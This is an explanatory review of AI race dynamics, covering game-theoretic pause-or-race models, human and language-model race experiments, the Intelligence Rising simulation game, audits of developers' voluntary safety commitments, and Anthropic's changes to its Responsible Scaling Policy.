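The teams in this model choose once, at the same time, so they can't respond to each other. The quantities also have no real-world units. Nobody can say whether today's leading developer is ahead by 0.2 or by 0.02, so the formula shows whether each factor raises or lowers the risk but can't give the actual risk.

### Why a willing developer might still race

A simpler game shows why trust matters. Two developers each decide whether to pause or race. Each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race, and a developer that pauses alone gets 0. The result depends on what a developer gets for racing while its rival pauses.

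If the payoff from racing while the rival pauses is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (5 instead of 4) or races (2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and receive 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get from pausing together.

If the payoff is 3, the game is an assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma. A developer now does best by pausing if its rival pauses and by racing if its rival races. Suppose it thinks the rival will pause with probability p:

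- Pausing is worth 4p.
- Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals 2 + p.

Pausing is worthwhile if p is at least 2/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from pausing for every possible p, so a developer would race even if it were certain its rival would pause.

In an assurance game, good evidence about rivals can be enough to get developers to pause, and an embedded evaluator might provide it. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs, which a promise without a penalty does not do. A fine of more than 2 on any developer that races would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. A voluntary agreement could have the same effect if each developer paid a deposit of that size and lost it by racing.

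More rivals make assurance much harder. A developer might have five rivals, such as the four other large American companies and one Chinese company. If one defection spoils the pause and the rivals decide independently, each must be about 92% likely to keep to the pause for there to be a 2/3 chance that all five do (0.92^5 ≈ 0.66).

The threshold for p has a general form. If a developer receives R when both pause, S when it pauses alone, T when it races against a rival that pauses and P when both race, then in an assurance game it should pause when

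p ≥ (P − S) / (P − S + R − T).

Five changes would make cooperation more likely: more trust between developers, a better outcome from pausing together, less harm to a developer that pauses alone, a smaller gain from racing alone, and a worse outcome when everyone races. For instance, if a government compensated a developer that had paused alone, raising its payoff from 0 to 1, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

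Researchers disagree about which of these games matches reality. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that advocates of racing generally have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. It sets out their case as a payoff table and then disputes it, arguing that they overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. It also warns readers to take only the order of the payoffs seriously. The same applies to the numbers above. Their order determines which game it is, but the 2/3 comes from invented values.

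Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states face a trust dilemma over superintelligence. They start from the racers' own assumption that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. A rival that believed this might attack data centers before the project was finished. The winner might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat a superpower's army, and even if it kept control, whoever ran the system could gain enough power to end democracy at home. Informed states that cared most about survival would therefore prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if they expected others to. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states could avoid the race if they could verify that nobody was running such a project.

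Whether a state pauses may also depend on its position in the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing. Their choice depends on the capability gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would cause and uncertainty about the technology. A state that is ahead may be able to pause, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

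These arguments apply only partly to companies, which have investors and don't fear invasion. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if every competitor joined, which is slight evidence that some developers see their situation as an assurance game. But they gave up nothing by saying so, and a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe that it favored such a pause.

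### When shared danger restrains developers

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers will race as if there were no danger, however large the danger is. A catastrophe harms every developer equally, whoever causes it, so a developer comparing waiting with deploying counts the same loss on both sides, and the two losses cancel.

The loss from a catastrophe cancels out of the decision to pause only if the developer is convinced that pausing won't change the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a developer would lose 100 in a catastrophe, which has a 30% chance of happening whether or not it pauses, because a rival will go ahead anyway. Its expected loss is 30 either way, so it has no reason to pause. If pausing would lower the chance to 20%, perhaps because the rival would slow down too, it reduces the developer's expected loss by 10. The developer should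 accept a pause that lowers its profit by up to that amount.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes instead that the danger depends on what the firms do. Each of two firms advances at the same speed until it decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on the leading firm's technology. When the risk is low compared with the profits from further progress, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When it is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops.

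If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by the point where one more step would raise a firm's profits by the same percentage as the risk of ruin it carries, for example 3% more profit for a 3% risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. So profit-seeking firms can stop without a law, but perhaps much later than the public would like, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

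The same economists later studied pacing, in which a firm can slow down and speed up again. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, representing progress in safety research. Disaster is possible only when the most advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's capability grows.

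In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether pacing can last depends on how their measure of danger, the effective hazard, compares with two benefits of going faster. The first is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. The second, which is larger, is the extra profit growth a firm gets by racing while its rival's capability stays the same. If the hazard is below the first benefit, the firms race and permanent pacing isn't an equilibrium. If it is above the second, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at every point isn't. If it is between the two, both pacing and racing are possible.

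Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' maximum speed. The two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 1.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9, at which both firms would be better off pacing than racing. But if the follower will race regardless, a leader that slows down until the follower catches up earns about 1.5% less over time than one that races immediately. This small loss is enough to keep both racing. Two developers that would willingly pace can therefore behave exactly like two that never would, so their past behavior is weak evidence of what they would do under a credible agreement.

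Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms each make pacing easier to sustain. The effect of patience is worrying because developers that need to show growth before their next fundraising round have reason to be impatient. The model assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold is and how quickly danger rises above it. Real developers disagree about both, and one that thinks the danger is low may keep racing when the others believe that everyone would gain by slowing down.

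### What rivals can see

A developer can also cheat on an agreement to pace by keeping its best models secret. Fudenberg and Koh study this by assuming that each developer sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys its model. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development and the delay is six months, a cheating developer can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. In the middle range of danger, pacing can generally last only if the delay is short enough. An embedded evaluator could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

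Armstrong and colleagues' result seems to conflict with this, because in their race more information makes disaster more likely. The two models differ in what developers can do with the information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how close their rivals are and then make a single choice, so learning that a rival is close only encourages them to cut safety. In the pacing model, a developer can respond when it discovers that a rival has cheated, and the threat of a response discourages cheating. Evaluators would therefore probably help by reporting whether each developer was keeping to an agreed pace. Publishing exactly how close the rivals are, with no agreement in force, could make things worse.

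Even information about compliance can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* includes a version of its model in which each firm suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. With little trust, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. With moderate trust, either outcome is possible. In that middle range, better monitoring can at first remove the equilibrium in which both stop early. A firm that will quickly learn when its rival stops loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, so both may wait even if both want a pause. Still faster detection makes early stopping possible again.

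### What one developer's restraint achieves

Level 1 plans need a developer to slow down even if its rivals don't. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much this would achieve in a race between three developers. Each developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

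| | Share of computing for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

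The gap between racing and the common rule comes from what each developer counts when it considers another month of delay. Under a common rule, developers accept the month if it lowers the cumulative danger by at least 0.25%, which is the value they lose by waiting a month for their reward. A racing developer requires a reduction of at least 8.3%. It counts only a third of the danger its own research creates, which raises the threshold from 0.25% to 0.75%. The other 7.5 percentage points come from the commercial prize, which a developer is more likely to win if it arrives early.

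The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12% if the prize didn't depend on speed. It would fall only to 33% if developers still competed for the prize but counted all the danger their own research created. So a developer could care about the danger to its rivals as much as the danger to itself and still take large risks to win.

When one developer adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less than under a common rule. If that developer slows only slightly, its rivals may speed up or slow down, depending on how large the prize is compared with the rest of their business. Without enforcement, a promise by all three developers to keep to the slow pace wouldn't last, because at that pace another month of delay lowers the risk by only 0.25%, so each would gain by speeding up.

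Requiring more safety research without limiting speed helps less than one might expect. Gan considers a rule that every developer must devote 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5%. The developers respond by moving the rest of their computing into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. For a similar reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

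Gan presents these numbers as a scenario. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing into research, then set the strength of competition in the model to match. The model is therefore not evidence that developers are racing this fast. It also leaves out revenue from customers during the race, so a slowdown looks cheaper than it would be for a company like Anthropic, which might lose billions of dollars a quarter. The comparison between one developer's restraint and a common rule is more useful than any of the percentages.

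### Experiments with people and language models

The models described so far assume that developers calculate their best move. In evolutionary models, developers instead copy successful strategies, which then spread. *To regulate or not* (2019) introduced such a race, in which teams that follow safety procedures pay a cost and advance more slowly. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team may be caught and earn nothing.

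In such a race, whether cutting corners is worthwhile depends partly on the chance of being found out. Suppose an unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast as a safe rival and takes 60% of the market, whereas it would have taken 50% by playing safe. If it loses all its customers when found out, then, leaving aside the cost of safety procedures, cutting corners is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being found out exceeds one in six, because 60% × 5/6 = 50%. The penalty in this model depends on customers learning about the violation and caring enough to leave.

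Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar race on 338 people online. Pairs of players took the role of competing companies and repeatedly chose Safe or Unsafe. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two shared the prize if they were level. A winner could then lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

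With a 90% maximum, the incentives strongly favor safety if the other player is safe. Two players who always choose Safe for nine rounds earn 59 units each. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a safe opponent will win, but can expect only about 12 units after allowing for the setback. But people in this group chose Unsafe often, and no less often than those who faced a 60% maximum. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted a difference between the groups. They had also predicted that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but found no sign that it did.

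The opponent's behavior was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more, but this result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that the patterns don't prove cause and effect.

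If developers behave like these players, defection could spread quickly among them, and a larger danger might not stop it. But the setback in the experiment affected only the player who caused it, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. The players also had little money at stake and no board, regulator or reputation to consider. Their choices are better evidence of how people react to a competitor than of what a company would give up.

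Language models are a poor substitute for human players, at least in this game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the race with frontier models as the players and extended it to more than two companies. The models' policies were more extreme and less varied than people's. A developer that asked its own model how rivals would respond to a pause could therefore get a misleading answer.

### Intelligence Rising

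Simulation games give players more freedom than experiments do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the race to radically transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did). The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and totaled almost 200 hours. Most had 8 to 12 players, and five conference sessions had 20 to 60, which suggests that several hundred people took part.

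Players usually form four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses its policies and how to divide its AI research, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can also keep their actions secret. If a team builds the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps determine whether the system is safe, and teams that have done more safety research have better odds.

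Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, and in those at least one well-resourced team usually tried to defect. One company signed a treaty promising not to advance AI capabilities until the safety research was complete, then kept advancing them in secret. Company teams often stressed safety when talking to governments but neglected it in their own research, especially near the end of a game. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

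The facilitators nevertheless saw some restraint. In almost every game, at least one team championed safety, sometimes after its players recognized the danger midway through. In some games, players paused before AI reached human-level generality, which often prevented a catastrophe. Companies that cooperated usually did so because a government had nationalized them or drawn them into a public-private partnership. The best results came when players recognized the stakes early, built trust over several simulated years and then signed agreements with strong verification. This fits the formal models fairly well, because players held back when someone compelled them or when they had good reason to trust each other.

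These findings call for caution. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote up what they saw. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and give no overall rate of cooperation. Some of the rules may also have encouraged defection. After an agreement, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it wanted to comply or defect, which reminded every team that it could defect. A team that cheated near the end also had little retaliation to fear, while in the pacing model the threat of retaliation is what stops firms from cheating.

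The players were better informed than most. In at least ten games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance. But groups from AI companies arranged only four of the sessions, and even those players had no revenue to lose by delaying. Real executives would lose a lot of money by waiting, but they would also have to live with the consequences of a disaster, so it is hard to know which way these differences bias the results.

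## What audits of voluntary commitments found

Developers have been making written safety promises to governments since 2023, with no penalty for breaking them. Several groups have each audited many companies against those promises. The results show how much companies differ, which matters for any plan that fails if one developer defects.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies promised to:

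1. have staff and outsiders probe models for dangerous abilities and flaws, known as red-teaming
2. work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations and safety tests
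7. prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

None of the eight obliges a company to delay or withhold a model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found evidence that the company had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

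The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The four frontier developers in the group (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) averaged about 77%. The 52% average covers a much wider group, including companies such as Adobe and Salesforce that are not trying to build the most capable models.

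Companies that signed earlier scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6% according to the paper's text, or about 43% when calculated from the individual scores it lists. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better match for the first group's business practices.

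Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta, scored zero. Some of the eleven barely develop their own models, so the commitment had little relevance to their business.

On the indicator for sharing information with government, Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only if there was public evidence that it had shared non-public information. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, but membership earned no point because the researchers found no evidence that companies passed non-public information through it. Testifying to Congress or selling AI to federal agencies didn't count either. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 1 because they had signed memoranda that let the institute examine their models directly. The other 14 companies scored 0, for a pass rate of 12.5%.

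That zero lowered Google's score by 3.3 percentage points, but it doesn't mean Google shared nothing with governments. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had given earlier Gemini models to Britain's AI Safety Institute for evaluation. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers credited this material under public reporting instead.

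### The Munich election accord

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord at a security conference in Munich, promising to help keep deceptive AI content out of elections. Their eight pledges included detecting such content, responding to it and telling the public about their efforts. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), a review by the Brennan Center, a nonprofit law and policy institute, examined three opportunities the companies had to report their progress.

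About 85% of the accord's 27 signatories gave some information to Senator Mark Warner after he wrote to them in May 2024. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. The reports that companies submitted addressed an average of 66.4% of the pledges.

Some reports were specific, such as Google's, which described a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. The social media platform X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", without explaining what they did. The Brennan Center accepted every claim without checking it, so its figures measure how well companies reported their work rather than the quality of the work itself.

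Companies were almost twice as likely to answer Senator Warner as to answer the Brennan Center, a nonprofit. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Warner wrote before the American election and the Brennan Center wrote after it. But a senator can also hold hearings and propose laws, so the difference is weak evidence that companies do more when a public authority asks than they would voluntarily.

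### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made more demanding promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They included all five large American developers, as well as Mistral of France and Zhipu of China (now called Z.ai). The list later grew to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

In a text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. That promise does not depend on what rivals do, so keeping it could require level 1 willingness.

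After the deadline, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked whether companies had met the commitments. It found that six had fully met them, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The group's press release, published in the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), lists Mistral, Meta and xAI among those that missed at least one component.

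Meta and xAI now have frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline. Writing a framework is a much smaller burden than pausing, and the company can choose thresholds that suit it. Failing to write one is therefore fairly strong evidence that a company would not voluntarily accept a costly constraint.

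Publishing a framework is much weaker evidence of willingness, because a company can publish one that barely constrains it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard cannot fully explain the low scores.

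Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, although the Seoul thresholds were supposed to specify this. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A developer with a vague enough framework could continue a dangerous project without clearly breaking its commitments.

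### Late and missing model reports

The Seoul companies also promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in assessing their models. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June.

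PauseAI (2025), a campaign group, published a letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay, to the lack of detail about outside testing and to Google's refusal to tell journalists whether government agencies had taken part. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had tested Gemini 2.5. In July, a member of Parliament had asked the government for its assessment of Google's compliance, and the minister answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

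Google had called Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview", and the lawmakers asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Their definition seems reasonable, since a dangerous model can do harm whether or not it is called a preview. Three weeks is a short delay, but the promise was also easy to keep, because a company that had finished its safety tests could have waited to release the model until it had written them up.

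OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models did better on many benchmarks. This defense has some basis in the White House commitments, which cover only models more powerful than those already available. It would not have worked for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google advertised as ahead of its competitors by "meaningful margins". Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but Nolan describes it as about as brief as Google's.

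### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes an index that covers more than companies' promises. For the July 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using evidence gathered up to June 3 on 37 indicators. The institute also recorded whether each company had answered a voluntary G7 questionnaire about its safety practices.

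| Company | Overall grade (4.3 is the maximum) | Seoul commitments | G7 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Signed; published a framework | Answered |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Signed; published a framework | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Signed; published a framework | Answered |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Signed; published a framework | No answer |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | Signed; no framework | No answer; based outside the G7 |
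| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | Did not sign | No answer; based outside the G7 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Signed; published a framework | No answer |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Did not sign | No answer; based outside the G7 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Signed; no framework | No answer |

Four of these companies also appear in the White House audit, where OpenAI ranked just ahead of Anthropic. Google and Meta ranked third and fourth of the four in both studies. No company scored above D+ for its preparations to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

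The three Chinese companies did badly, but their grades are hard to compare with the others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) cautions that its indicators reward self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture. China also regulates advanced AI already, so companies there have less reason to write their own rules. For the 2026 edition, the institute gave its panel a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this bias. DeepSeek and Alibaba made no promises at Seoul that they could have broken. Their low grades are therefore poor evidence about whether they would obey a binding rule.

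Z.ai did make the Seoul promise, but it had still not published the document it promised there. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only one in the index to sign a 2025 statement calling for a much more demanding measure, a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

The index partly reflects its makers' views. Its indicators include whether a company signed the superintelligence statement and whether it answered the institute's own survey. The panelists chose how much weight to give each indicator. A company could lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, even if it had kept all its promises.

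### When silence counts as failure

All these audits depend heavily on what companies disclose. In the White House study, a company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose how scores the same as one that leaves them exposed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish information.

Defenders of the audits can reply that the companies had also committed to disclosure, and the texts of the commitments mostly support this. The White House signatories agreed to publish model reports that included their red-teaming and safety procedures. Transparency was one of the eight Munich pledges. At Seoul, companies promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They were to share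 even those withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

This reply works well for a missing model card or safety framework, but less well for the security of model weights, because a detailed account could help a thief. Still, a company can say that a safeguard exists without explaining how it works. Anthropic disclosed that it had a program against insider threats, and at least one company met each of the other two indicators on weight security.

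The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information about threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum did not disclose which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had shared. Without these details, an auditor cannot tell whether the companies exchanged serious warnings or trivial ones.

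Vague promises can also make scores too high. The White House signatories committed to "protecting children" but set no standard for success. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even when a company's other behavior contradicted it. Meta therefore earned the point for its partnerships with child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

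### Do companies keep the promises that pay?

The White House scores only partly support the expectation that companies will keep promises that help their business and neglect those that only cost them money. The table's middle column is a judgment about incentives and does not come from the study.

| Promise | Effect on the company's business | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report a model's capabilities | Advertises the product | 16 of 16 companies |
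| Report inappropriate uses | Helps shift blame for misuse to customers | 15 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | Improves reputation at little cost | 16 of 16 |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | Takes engineering work; some customers may dislike it | 84% average among the eight companies that make them |
| Share information with other companies | Brings useful warnings but may help rivals | 9 of 16 |
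| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Finds defects cheaply | 34% average |
| Protect model weights | Guards a main asset | 17% average |
| Share non-public information with government | Exposes problems to a possible regulator | 2 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand AI | Provides cheap publicity | 0 of 16 |

Companies scored worse on protecting model weights than on any of the other seven commitments. This should have been one of the easiest promises to keep, since a developer that loses its weights loses much of what it sells. The White House text calls them "core intellectual property". Companies also did poorly on bounties, even though these are cheap and useful, and did well on watermarking, which benefits them less obviously.

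Visibility probably explains these scores better than profit does. Anyone can see a capability report or a watermark, but outsiders can't see most of what makes security good. Comparing only the items that belong in public reports removes much of this problem. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities and 15 reported inappropriate uses, but no more than 13 met any one of the other five indicators for public reporting, such as those on limitations, safety evaluations and societal risks. OpenAI, the top scorer, missed the one on limitations. A company that was already writing about its model could have added such information with little effort, so this gap suggests that commercial interest affects what companies disclose, although the gap may be as small as two companies.

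None of these audits scored whether companies kept the most expensive promise, to withhold a model if it is too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute reports only that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. High marks for reports and watermarks are therefore little evidence that a company would give up revenue or a lead over competitors.

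A company may also have kept a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. Suppose a company would have met 22 of the 30 White House indicators without signing anything, and met 25 after signing. It would score 83%, but the promise would account for only 10 percentage points of that. Measuring a promise's effect would require comparing companies' practices before and after they signed, or comparing signers with similar companies that did not sign. None of these audits made either comparison. The effect is even harder to isolate for recent safety frameworks, because California now requires large developers to publish them.

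## Commitments weakened and warnings set aside

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, having never had to pause under it. The company keeps old versions of the policy online with a log of changes, so outsiders can trace how the promise weakened.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

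In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). This looked like a level 1 promise because the sentence contained no condition about rivals.

However, another part of the policy contained an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward an imminent global catastrophe. The October 2024 version dropped the need for an emergency and said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent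 safeguards. Anthropic would then make a case to the US government for regulation. From that point the promise was conditional in principle, although many readers still took it to be binding.

Anthropic also relaxed smaller requirements. In October 2024 it extended the usual interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next capability level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first put its security standard into effect, it decided that the standard need not stop sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk. Other revisions added new thresholds, but Mowshowitz complains that requirements tended to change when they became inconvenient.

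### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. The table compares it with the earlier versions, drawing partly on Williams and Freund. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards that includes security against theft and filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons.

| Subject | Earlier versions (2023–2025) | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
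| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | No general promise to pause; delays in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Rivals are careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic need not adopt the stronger safeguards in the first place |
| Models that help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
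| Theft of models by states | Anthropic promises protection at higher capability levels | Anthropic recommends protection to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic makes a case that the risk is acceptable once a model can do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic recommends such a case to the industry, starting at a higher level of capability |
| Future safeguards | Standards for up to two levels ahead | A roadmap of public goals that do not bind the company |
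| Reports | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models and the reasons for continuing |
| Outside review of risk | Input from outside experts | A full public review, but required only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models |

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it will delay until it has matched their precautions. If a single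 competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

These promises do not commit Anthropic to any delay if several developers are close together and one of them is careless. Race models predict the least caution in this situation.

A delay could also end before the safety work is finished. Suppose Anthropic leads by four months and needs six to make a model safe. After perhaps three months, it might decide its lead was no longer significant, and it could then resume with half the work undone. Anthropic would make this judgment itself, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

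### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In Gan's race model, one developer's slowdown achieves much less than a common rule but still lowers the risk. A lone pause would probably do harm only if the companies that took the lead were noticeably more dangerous than Anthropic, or if Anthropic's safety work depended heavily on having the strongest models. Both conditions are plausible, but any developer would like to believe them about itself.

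Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected competition to force it to choose. The company writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be hard to apply. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. This left Anthropic with weak evidence for persuading other companies and governments to act. Meanwhile, the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

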